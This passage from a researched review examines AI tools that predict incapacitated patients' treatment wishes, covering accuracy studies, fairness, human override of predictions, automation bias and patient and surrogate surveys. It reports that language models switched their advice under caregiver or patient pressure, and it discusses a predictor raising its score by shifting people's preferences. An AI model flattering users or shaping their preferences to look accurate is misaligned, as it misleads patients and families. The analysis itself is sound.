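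However, the scoring put partners at a slight disadvantage. They earned no point for answering "don't know", whereas a program or a fixed rule always gives an answer and is sometimes right by luck. If Starke and colleagues scored partners the same way, this explains some of the program's lead. When doctors are treating a real patient, "I don't know" is more useful than a confident mistake, because they then know to look for other evidence.

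The question about life-prolonging measures is closest to S's situation. If women of her age felt as these older Swiss people did, a rule that predicted refusal for everyone would be right almost 95% of the time. A P4 could hardly improve on that accuracy, and its main use would be to find the few people who want treatment. Of 1,000 patients like her, 54 would want treatment to continue, and the rule would be wrong about all of them. If a P4 found 27 of those 54 but wrongly put 27 others in the same group, it would also make 54 mistakes. The two methods would then be equally accurate but wrong about different patients.

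### Tests of language models

A P4 would depend on a language model, and there is less evidence about those. Thiha and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on medical dilemmas and reported 81.7% accuracy in a study of 12 patient-surrogate pairs. That is well above the Swiss program's score, but the sample is very small. If the agent's accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy would run from about 72% to 91%. At the low end, the agent would be only slightly more accurate than the surrogates in older studies.

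*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports that participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time, a still higher figure. The project's "patient co-pilot" presents a person with a series of scenarios and learns how they rank longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests a treatment in a new scenario and shows which values led to the suggestion. The team is now extending the prototype as a proof of concept.

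Agreement can be easier to achieve than accuracy, because some people who see a suggestion before they make up their minds will go along with it. Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* raises a related worry about any system trained only to predict accurately. Such a system can improve its score by learning people's preferences or by making those preferences easier to predict, and nothing in its training favours the first method. A P4 cannot change the preferences of an unconscious patient, but a co-pilot that people consult for years while they are well could gradually change theirs, and the rise in agreement would look as if it had learned their preferences better.

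Simulated patients avoid this problem, because their answers exist before the model makes its prediction. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 some of the choices made by simulated cancer patients and asked it to predict the rest. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time (confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%). In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. If each question offered two options, 53% is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4 did better when the options differed more noticeably.

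These patients may also have been easier to predict than real ones. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* says that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which everyone had similar preferences, and that it is unclear whether models can predict the choices of people who differ from one another, which is what a P4 is meant to do.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how real individuals would allocate donor kidneys. Showing each model 20 of a person's earlier decisions produced little or no improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy when respondents had to choose and 76% when they could be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the person's choices, but the language models did not use it when it was in a prompt.

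Choosing who should get a kidney differs from choosing one's own treatment. The kidney study only added examples to the question, whereas a P4's designers would also fine-tune the model itself. Still, the result suggests that developers should compare any P4 with a much simpler program trained on the same answers. If the simple program does as well, a hospital could use it and would have less reason to collect people's emails.

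### When the model is told what the patient values

A P4 has to work out what a patient values and then which treatment fits those values. Some researchers have tested the second step separately by giving a model the values. *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this for surrogate decisions.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, measured how far a patient's stated values change a language model's advice. He took one cancer case and one heart case from the records of American Medicaid patients and gave them to four models. He presented each case either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of the treatment they recommended on a scale from 1 to 5.

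The models' written answers acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, or 13% to 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit his formula.) Where Basu could say in advance which way the rating should move, it moved that way 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

A small change is not always a mistake, because one treatment may suit people with quite different values. Basu had no independent measure of how much the ratings should have changed. He presents the study as a pilot, in which he used only two cases, asked each question once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Even so, relatives should not assume that the patient's values affected a recommendation just because it mentions them.

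The models also differed in aggressiveness when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. If S had left little relevant writing, a P4's prediction might depend heavily on which company's model her hospital had bought. Her husband and parents could not tell this from a single answer.

### Whether the wording changes the answer

Sharadin objects to the P4 on technical grounds. Earp and colleagues argued that language models are prediction machines, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences. He replies that climate models are also prediction machines, and nobody would use one to predict whether a patient wants a ventilator. Training a model to predict the next word does not obviously prepare it to predict a patient's choices.

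The comparison is a little unfair, since people write about illness, fear and their parents' deaths, and atmospheric data contain nothing similar. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. They say this is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. The result makes the idea more plausible, but predictions of medical choices still need to be tested separately.

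His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the politeness, punctuation or vocabulary of a question can change a language model's output even when the meaning stays the same. He cites research in which models were more likely to give inaccurate information if the question suggested that the user was uneducated. Developers could look for a wording that works well, but the best wording differs between models, and fine-tuning can change it. Every patient's P4 would be a separately fine-tuned model, so a question that worked well in trials might work badly for S.

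Earp and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question in several ways and combining the answers, a technique called prompt ensembling. If S's P4 predicted that she would refuse tube feeding for 19 of 20 wordings, her doctors could at least rule out an accident of phrasing. If it did so for only 11, they would know not to rely on the prediction. But every wording could produce the same wrong answer if the model had learned something false about her.

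The opinions of the person asking can also change a model's answer. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), models advised on treatment over several turns of conversation. By the fifth turn, they had switched their answers in 44.7% of cases when a caregiver said they preferred an inferior option, compared with 15.2% in neutral conversations. When the patient expressed the preference, the figures were 45.3% and 14.5%.

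A tool that predicts a patient's wishes should treat her own remarks very differently from her father's. If S's relatives could argue with her P4, the most persistent might get the answer they wanted. A hospital could reduce this risk by fixing the questions in advance and either keeping relatives' opinions out of the conversation or recording them separately as evidence.

### What counts as a correct prediction

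All these accuracy figures measure how well predictions match people's answers about imagined cases. In the Swiss survey, people said whether they would want CPR in their current state of health, and 85% of Meier and colleagues' sample rated their health as good or better. A tool that predicts their answers well may not predict what they would want after a severe stroke.

People also change their answers, which limits how accurate any tool can appear. Suppose each person has a settled preference but gives an answer that doesn't match it with probability *e*, independently each time. Two answers from the same person will agree with probability

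(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If people repeat their answers 85% of the time, about 8% of their answers differ from their settled preferences, so a tool that predicted those preferences perfectly would match only about 92% of the answers. Researchers should therefore ask some participants the same questions twice, to tell a tool's mistakes from people's inconsistency.

Nobody can check a prediction with the patient it concerns. Earp and colleagues think researchers can come closer to real decisions by studying people who are about to lose capacity. The tool would make predictions using only material from before the illness, and researchers would compare them with what patients said shortly before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterwards. Patients' answers before and after might differ, but the study would involve people facing the decision. Such a study would be difficult to run because few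 people know when they are about to lose capacity, and those who do (before planned surgery, for example) may differ from patients like S.

Scholars also disagree about what the tool should predict. In the editorial *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) discuss what Brudney calls the Hypothetical Question, namely what treatment the patient would choose in this situation. The accuracy tests are all based on that question. Schwan, as Earp and colleagues accepted in their reply, would instead have the tool find the treatment that best fits the patient's values.

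A patient who badly wants to live might refuse an intravenous drug only because he is terrified of needles. Under the usual test, a tool is correct if it predicts his refusal and wrong if it recommends the drug. Developers who tried to improve their scores on this test could therefore make the tool worse by Schwan's standard.

Researchers could get closer to Schwan's target by explaining the options, giving people time to think, and then comparing the tool's predictions with their later answers. One user of the planning website PreCare would probably have accepted every treatment, but refused them all after learning how often resuscitation fails. A tool that predicted the first answer would be scored as correct in an ordinary survey, but wrong in this test. The later answer seems the better guide to what that person valued, although an explanation can push people towards the view of whoever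 gives it. Some people remain torn however long they think, and for them the tool should report that neither option clearly fits better.

### Who bears the errors

A tool's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a tool is right for 78% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 48% of everyone else (these figures are invented). Its overall accuracy is 75%, which sounds better than surrogates, but for patients in the smaller group it is slightly less accurate than a coin toss. A study can detect this problem only if it includes enough people from each group. Only 13 of Meier and colleagues' 667 respondents spoke Italian, far too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy among Italian speakers.

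In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) discusses this problem for do-not-resuscitate orders, which instruct staff not to attempt CPR. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have such an order. Ahmad attributes this partly to cultural differences in what people want and partly to historical mistrust of medicine. An algorithm trained on these records would predict that a Black patient is less likely to want an order, without identifying the reason.

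Developers could correct the tool by making it recommend these orders equally often in every group, but Ahmad objects that this could erase real differences in what people want. They could instead make its errors equally common in every group, which seems closer to what patients need. To do this, they must know what patients in each group want, and hospital records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A survey would be a better source than past orders, if people trust the researchers enough to answer frankly.

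Equal error rates would still not be enough, according to Ahmad, because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. If doctors wrongly withhold CPR, the patient dies. If they wrongly give it, relatives and clinicians can still review the decision. Let *r* be the probability that the patient would refuse CPR, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding it then does less expected harm only if

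*r* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

If wrongly withholding CPR is *k* times as bad as giving CPR the patient would have refused, and *k* is 4, doctors should withhold CPR only when the probability of refusal is above 80%. No dataset can supply the value of *k*, and people will disagree about it. Some patients would consider unwanted resuscitation worse than dying too soon, because it may leave them in the condition they most feared.

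A threshold like this works only if the tool's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of refusing would refuse. A tool with an average accuracy of 70% could still be very useful if it correctly identified the patients for whom it was right 95% of the time. If its confidence were poorly calibrated, doctors could not tell those patients from the ones for whom its predictions were no better than guesses. Developers would need to check calibration within each group as well as overall.

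Ahmad expects a model built on the patient's own data to misrepresent minorities much less than one trained on the whole population. That may be true for patients who leave plenty of data, but some people write little or have good reason not to discuss their health online. Mr T may be one of them. The Swiss results come from older adults in a different country, so they are weak evidence that a population-based prediction would be right about him.

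Hospitals have not yet had to deal with these errors. Ahmad wrote in 2025 that nobody had deployed AI surrogates in clinical care, and the Singapore project is still a proof of concept. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that designers have neglected the setting and timing of real decisions, and uses neurological intensive care as its example. A patient with a severe brain injury may need a decision quickly, while the prognosis is still changing. A tool tested once on a fixed description of a case may be much less accurate there because the description may be wrong by the next morning.

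## What happens to accuracy when people review the prediction

If everyone followed a preference predictor, patients would get the treatment they wanted as often as the predictor was right. When relatives and doctors can override it, accuracy also depends on which predictions they reject. Decisions become more accurate if most of the predictions they reject are wrong, but less accurate if they reject predictions at random and the predictor is right more than half the time.

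### A simple model of overriding

The model below is only an illustration, because there seem to be no measured override rates for preference predictors. Suppose doctors must either attempt CPR or withhold it, and the patient would have wanted one or the other. The tool picks the right option with probability *t*. Reviewers override it at a rate *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong. With only two options, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right decision. A decision therefore comes out right if the tool is right and the reviewers leave it alone, or if the tool is wrong and they override it. The final accuracy is

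*t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*w*.

Review improves on the tool if it fixes more mistakes than it creates, so (1 − *t*)*w* must be larger than *tr*. Rearranged, this is

*w*/*r* > *t*/(1 − *t*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct predictions the tool makes for each wrong one. When the tool is more accurate, reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct predictions they could wrongly change, so they have to be better at telling the two apart.

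If reviewers override 10% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones, they are four times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one. The table applies these hypothetical rates to accuracy figures from two real tests. The Swiss program that predicted CPR preferences was 70.6% accurate, and the language-model agent that Thiha and colleagues tried on 12 pairs was 81.7% accurate.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Weaker tool (70.6%) | Stronger tool (81.7%) |
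|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 706 | 817 |
| Correct predictions overridden | 71 | 82 |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 118 | 73 |
| Right after review | 753 | 808 |

The same reviewers raise the weaker tool's accuracy to about 75% and lower the stronger tool's to about 81%. Their review would leave accuracy unchanged for a tool that is right 80% of the time. With so few pairs in the test, the agent's true accuracy could easily be above or below 80%, so even someone who knew these override rates could not tell whether review would improve it.

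If a surrogate always insists on her own opinion, the decision is as accurate as she is, whatever the tool's accuracy. Surrogates averaged 68% accuracy in older studies. But her opinion is still useful evidence if somebody compares it with the prediction before deciding.

### When the tool and a relative agree or disagree

Suppose the surrogate gives her opinion separately, so that it serves as a second opinion. Let *s* be the probability that she is right, and suppose that her errors are independent of the tool's. They are both right with probability *ts* and both wrong with probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*). When they agree, the chance that they are right is

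*ts* / [*ts* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)].

With *s* at 68%, this is about 84% for the weaker tool and 90% for the stronger one. The person and the tool agree in roughly six cases out of ten, and their agreement justifies more confidence than either prediction alone.

When they disagree, the chance that the tool is the one that is right is

*t*(1 − *s*) / [*t*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*)*s*].

When a surrogate and the tool disagree, the weaker tool is right about 53% of the time and the stronger one about 68%. With the weaker tool, a daughter who disagrees has almost no reason to give way, and even a little specific evidence about her father should decide the matter. With the stronger tool, the odds are about two to one against her, so a general feeling that she knows him is not enough. But the 68% is an average across surrogates. If her father told her last month what he would want, she might be right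 nine times in ten on this question, and the stronger tool would then be right in only about a third of their disagreements.

S's husband and parents disagree, so a yes-or-no prediction will support one side. That side might claim that the tool's agreement makes their answer 84% likely to be right, but this ignores the relatives who disagree. If the two sides are equally reliable and all the errors are independent, their opinions cancel out, and the chance that the tool is right returns to 70.6%, the same as without any relative's opinion.

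The tool's errors and the surrogate's may well be correlated. A PPP tends to misjudge people with unusual wishes, and relatives may also assume that the patient wants what most people want. A P4 and a mother may both rely on the cheerful messages her son sent. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3 (an invented figure), the tool and the surrogate would agree more often, in about 70% of cases, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. When they agreed, they would be right 78% of the time with the weaker tool and 84% with the stronger one.

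Disagreements would then be rarer, but the stronger tool would be right in a larger share of them, about 75% instead of 68%. When both parties make the same mistake, they agree, so the remaining disagreements mostly reflect their difference in accuracy.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that humans and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other's. If the same were true of predicting treatment preferences, agreement between a relative and a tool would be stronger evidence than the calculation suggests. However, the study used written diagnostic cases, and doctors' mistakes about a disease may not resemble relatives' mistakes about what a patient would want.

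These percentages also combine separate studies, which asked different people about different treatments. A proper calculation needs both a relative's and a tool's prediction for the same patient. The Swiss survey recorded partners' predictions too, so researchers could use it to count how often the program and the partner made the same mistake.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

A dermatology study gives approximate real-world values for *r* and *w*. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned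 23 right ones.

The physicians did much better with CORA than they had alone, but worse than if they had accepted every answer it gave. Going by the counts, CORA by itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up wrong in about 10% of the cases where CORA was right, and right in about 34% of the cases where it was wrong.

These rates are close to the invented ones in the table. Using them in the model would raise the weaker preference predictor's accuracy to about 73% and lower the stronger one's to about 79%. The comparison is rough because the physicians chose between several options and were checking medical facts.

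The physicians accepted CORA's advice much more often when a citation seemed to support it. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation was supportive, and nobody randomised the citations, so the difference does not prove that the citations changed their minds. Trusting the citations was sensible on the whole, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the rest.

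CORA's results suggest that if a P4 showed the evidence behind its prediction, as Earp and colleagues want, it would help relatives accept correct predictions but make some wrong ones harder to reject. John's wife, for example, might start to doubt her memory that he had changed his mind if she saw his old email about strokes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which researchers deliberately put errors into AI advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the six cases contained errors.

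Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference in diagnostic reasoning on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

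The trial shows evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. But it compared bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show how the physicians would have done without any. Using ChatGPT was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it. Even if a P4 is optional, then, its mistakes may still mislead the relatives who choose to consult it.

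In a later trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). At least some of the harm from wrong advice is therefore avoidable.

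Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The difference between 19.8% and 45.5% is roughly a difference in *w*, and could determine whether review is worthwhile in the model.

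People also defer more when an answer is difficult to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can look at the image again, but S's husband can only search his memory and ask other people what they remember. This suggests that surrogates who know little about what the patient would want will defer most, which may be reasonable, since they have little to add. Deference is a problem when a surrogate does know something but decides that it can't be worth much compared with a computer's prediction.

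Automation bias does little harm if a tool is accurate enough. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. To improve on such a tool, reviewers would have to be 43 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. Preference predictors are unlikely to become this accurate, because people don't repeat their own answers that consistently.

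### Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second gap was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as treatment decisions often do.

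Earp and colleagues could cite these results as evidence that a tool helps people even when people make the final decision. Riddle could reply that leaving the decision to people loses part of the tool's advantage.

The effect of combining people with AI also depended on which performed better alone, and this matters more for preference predictors than the average does. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with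 the AI's help, which was higher than either achieved separately.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In the model's terms, the bird-watchers had a high enough ratio of *w* to *r* to improve on a tool of that accuracy, and the people reading hotel reviews did not. Surrogates average 68% accuracy, lower than both preference predictors in the table, which suggests that the typical surrogate would make the tool's predictions somewhat less accurate by reviewing them. But a wife who has discussed ventilators with her husband may be much more like the bird-watchers.

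The pooled experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested older systems. Later work with language models gives similar but less precise results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The difference was not statistically significant, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

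*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested the AI as both a first opinion and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again, people working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine such studies, but it found only ten that were eligible. Only two could be pooled for overall scores in diagnosis and management, and in these the clinicians who used a language model scored 4.88 points higher. A new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The average is therefore too uncertain to predict what would happen in a family meeting.

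### The missing experiments on surrogates

None of these experiments involved relatives reviewing a prediction of what a patient would want. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most of the evidence is about interpreting diagnostic material, with fewer studies of treatment decisions. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that let surrogates, or doctors acting for an incapacitated patient, override a preference predictor and then checked whether the person or the predictor was right.

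In the closest study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in four workshops trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in advance care planning, and they agreed with it 86.7% of the time. The National University of Singapore, where two of the paper's authors work, gives the same figure for its early prototype, so both reports may describe a single result. The agreement rate does not measure *r* or *w*, because people judging their own proxy know what they want, whereas a surrogate has to guess what the patient wants.

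Surrogates also lack a way to learn how much to trust the tool. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer had been right. When the AI explained its answers and participants got this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

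No study in the set varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues find the difference encouraging because better training might make people and AI more effective together. It is less encouraging for a P4. A P4 that explains its predictions belongs in the less successful group, because the people reviewing them can never learn the right answer. Most surrogates will also review only one prediction. Doctors will review many, but without feedback they could get used to the tool and still be no better at spotting its mistakes.

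Researchers could measure how often surrogates override a prediction tool by adding one step to the usual accuracy study. A relative would predict what a person with capacity would want, see the tool's prediction and then decide whether to change their own prediction. Researchers could identify mistaken overrides by comparing them with the person's own answer. The participants would be calmer than a family in intensive care, but the study would still be better evidence about surrogates than studies of dermatologists.

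### Confident wording and undue weight

Earp and colleagues, who designed the P4, warned in 2024 that a language model's confident tone could lead people to give its predictions undue weight. A model might write "She would not have wanted this" whether it has found ten relevant emails or none. They say developers need to address this before anyone considers clinical use. If the tool stated its uncertainty, as they suggest, its answer might also better reflect the views of patients who would have been torn themselves.

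The concern is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that had tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. CORA's physicians could resist fluent text, keeping their right answers in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong ones.

Stating the uncertainty also would not stop people from treating an algorithm's confidence as ethical authority, which Ahmad warns against. A P4 might justifiably estimate a 95% chance that a mother would refuse dialysis, but her children could not learn from that estimate whether she wanted a P4 to make the decision.

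In the model, reviewers who give the prediction undue weight override it less often, whether it is right or wrong, so accuracy moves towards what the tool would achieve alone. If confident wording halves both override rates, to 5% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, it also halves the accuracy that review adds or removes. Accuracy with the weaker tool falls from 75% to about 73%, and accuracy with the stronger one hardly changes.

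A small average loss in accuracy can include a much larger loss for patients for whom the tool is less accurate. In the earlier invented example, the tool is right for 78% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 48% of everyone else. Reviewers who override 10% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones would raise accuracy to 79% and 64%. If confident wording halved their override rates, accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point for the majority and by eight points for the minority. A trial that reported only the overall average would show a loss of little more than one point.

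## What patients, surrogates and clinicians want, and whether a tool eases the burden

Patients who care who decides for them may accept some loss of accuracy. Much of the evidence on this comes from one survey at the George Washington University Hospital and its clinics in Washington, DC. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers invited 1,955 patients from seven units, including the emergency department, oncology and dialysis, and 1,169 took part.

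### What patients want

Rid and colleagues report which goals these patients considered most important if they lost capacity. The most common was accuracy, meaning getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding the ones they didn't, though fewer than half (38.8%) put it first. Another 20.0% chose sparing their family stress or expense, and 14.6% chose having their family help decide. A quarter did not put any single goal first.

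In *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, by Wendler, Wesley and colleagues, 78.2% of the 229 patients who had already named a surrogate wanted that person to decide, and 21.8% preferred their doctors. Of the 822 who had not named anyone, 66.1% chose their family and 33.9% their doctors. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% of the patients interviewed wanted somebody else to take responsibility for decisions about life-sustaining treatment, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, the preference for relatives in the United States is especially strong among African-Americans, who report more suspicion that health systems limit which treatments they can receive.

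The Washington patients who preferred relatives most often said that their relatives knew what they would want. Surrogates guess wrongly about a third of the time, so some of these patients might change their minds if they knew that. As evidence, some supporters of the PPP have claimed that only 21.8% of patients would put their family's involvement first if the family did not know their wishes. But in Wendler and colleagues' results, 21.8% is the share of patients with a named surrogate who wanted their doctors to decide. Unless a separate question happened to produce the same percentage, the claim is a mistake.

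Earlier research found that a slight majority of patients would let their loved ones' judgment guide treatment even if it contradicted a hypothetical, perfect living will. These patients must have wanted their relatives involved for reasons beyond accuracy.

The Washington survey also described a PPP that doctors would use to look up which treatments people of the same gender and similar age, education and cultural background would want. At first, 55.2% called this a good idea and 44.9% a bad one. In two further questions, the researchers suggested that a PPP might reduce the family's stress or make patients more likely to get the treatment they wanted. They then asked how doctors should use the prediction if the respondent lost capacity in a car accident.

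| What doctors should do with the prediction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family or named surrogate, who then decides | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family or surrogate objects | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family or surrogate objects | 7.1% |
| Not use it at all | 15.2% |

The first three answers add up to 78.9%, a figure that supporters of the PPP often quote. About one respondent in six skipped the question, but even if all of them were opposed, support would still be about 66%.

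Support probably rose from 55% to 79% partly because the questions in between mentioned possible benefits, and partly because the most popular answer left the family in charge. The 79% is therefore best read as support for a PPP that works and that relatives can disregard. Hubbard and Greenblum's proposal to give the tool sole authority is closest to the third answer, which 7.1% chose. On the question about getting the right treatment, 13.3% wanted whichever approach was more accurate, even if it meant that their family did not help decide.

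African-American respondents were more likely than white respondents to call the PPP a good idea. Older people and people with lower incomes were also more likely to say so. These differences disappeared when respondents were asked about their own care. Most who explained their opposition to the tool said that nobody else was quite like them or that their family already knew their wishes. A few objected to stereotyping, including a gay Hispanic Catholic man with a low income who did not accept that he would want what other men of that description want.

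A P4 is meant to address his complaint, because it would learn from his own words. But these patients were asked about a tool that used only a few facts about them, so their support is weak evidence that they would let a language model read their emails.

Sim and colleagues' workshops in Singapore come closer to a P4. The 15 participants trained agents based on GPT-4o and tried them out in five scenarios about CPR. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about what to do. Participants suggested that such an agent could draw out their wishes, teach them about the choices ahead, defend their wishes in a legal dispute, or act as their proxy once a human had approved its decision.

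Six of the 15 participants could not name a person they trusted to act for them, which may explain some of the interest in an artificial advocate. All 15 were at least 40, most had a degree, and they had responded to social media posts about the study. They had trained the agent themselves, whereas S's husband would be looking at a model that he had not trained and could not correct from first-hand knowledge of her mind.

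It is still unclear how accurate a tool must be for people to accept it. The Washington questions included only the statement that a PPP "might" help, with no indication of how much. In 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they would publish findings on how accurate patients and relatives would require a P4 to be.

### What surrogates want

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Clinicians at four hospitals in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Washington referred them. Fourteen participants were African-American, 11 were the patient's spouse or partner, and 18 had made a decision for the patient within the past month. Nearly all the interviews lasted at least an hour and a half, long enough to explain a patient preference predictor properly.

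Participants rated their support for using a PPP from 1 to 10, assuming that it would make surrogates' predictions more accurate. Ten supported it strongly (8 or more), 11 moderately (5 to 7), and five did not support it.

Supporters valued the tool for guidance and reassurance as well as for its prediction. One woman, who had long made decisions for her husband, compared it to a road map that would mean she didn't have to start from scratch. Another participant thought it would teach surrogates what they were supposed to decide. A woman who had been married for over 60 years found it reassuring that other people had contributed answers to the tool, because she would feel less alone.

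A PPP could provide most of this even if it were not very accurate, but so could a good conversation with a doctor. The study cites research showing that clinicians often give surrogates no guidance, or conflicting guidance, on how to decide, a problem a hospital could fix without buying software.

The abstract attributes all five refusals to surrogates who decided by the patient's best interests, but the results section gives that reason for only two people. Another participant pointed out that if nobody was close to the patient, nobody could supply accurate information about them, which fairly describes Mr T's situation. One person feared that an algorithm could discriminate against minorities. Some participants, including supporters of the PPP, thought other surrogates might need one but they themselves did not, because they already knew what the patient wanted.

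Twenty-four of the 26 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the tool, because the surrogate has the responsibility. Five worried that hospitals might otherwise use it to deny patients expensive care.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* concludes that patients and surrogates fundamentally disagree about whose preferences should govern the decision. The Washington survey suggests a narrower disagreement, since 54.1% of those patients also wanted their family or named surrogate to decide after seeing the prediction. But they wanted doctors to provide it. Only 17% to 21%, depending on the question, chose the option of using whichever approach the family preferred. So many patients would let a surrogate reject the prediction but not refuse to hear it, whereas most of the surrogates thought surrogates should be able to do both.

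Neither study matched patients with their own surrogates. The 26 interviewees were a convenience sample, all from cities and mostly women. They may differ from the Washington patients' relatives, so we don't know how much patients and surrogates disagree within families.

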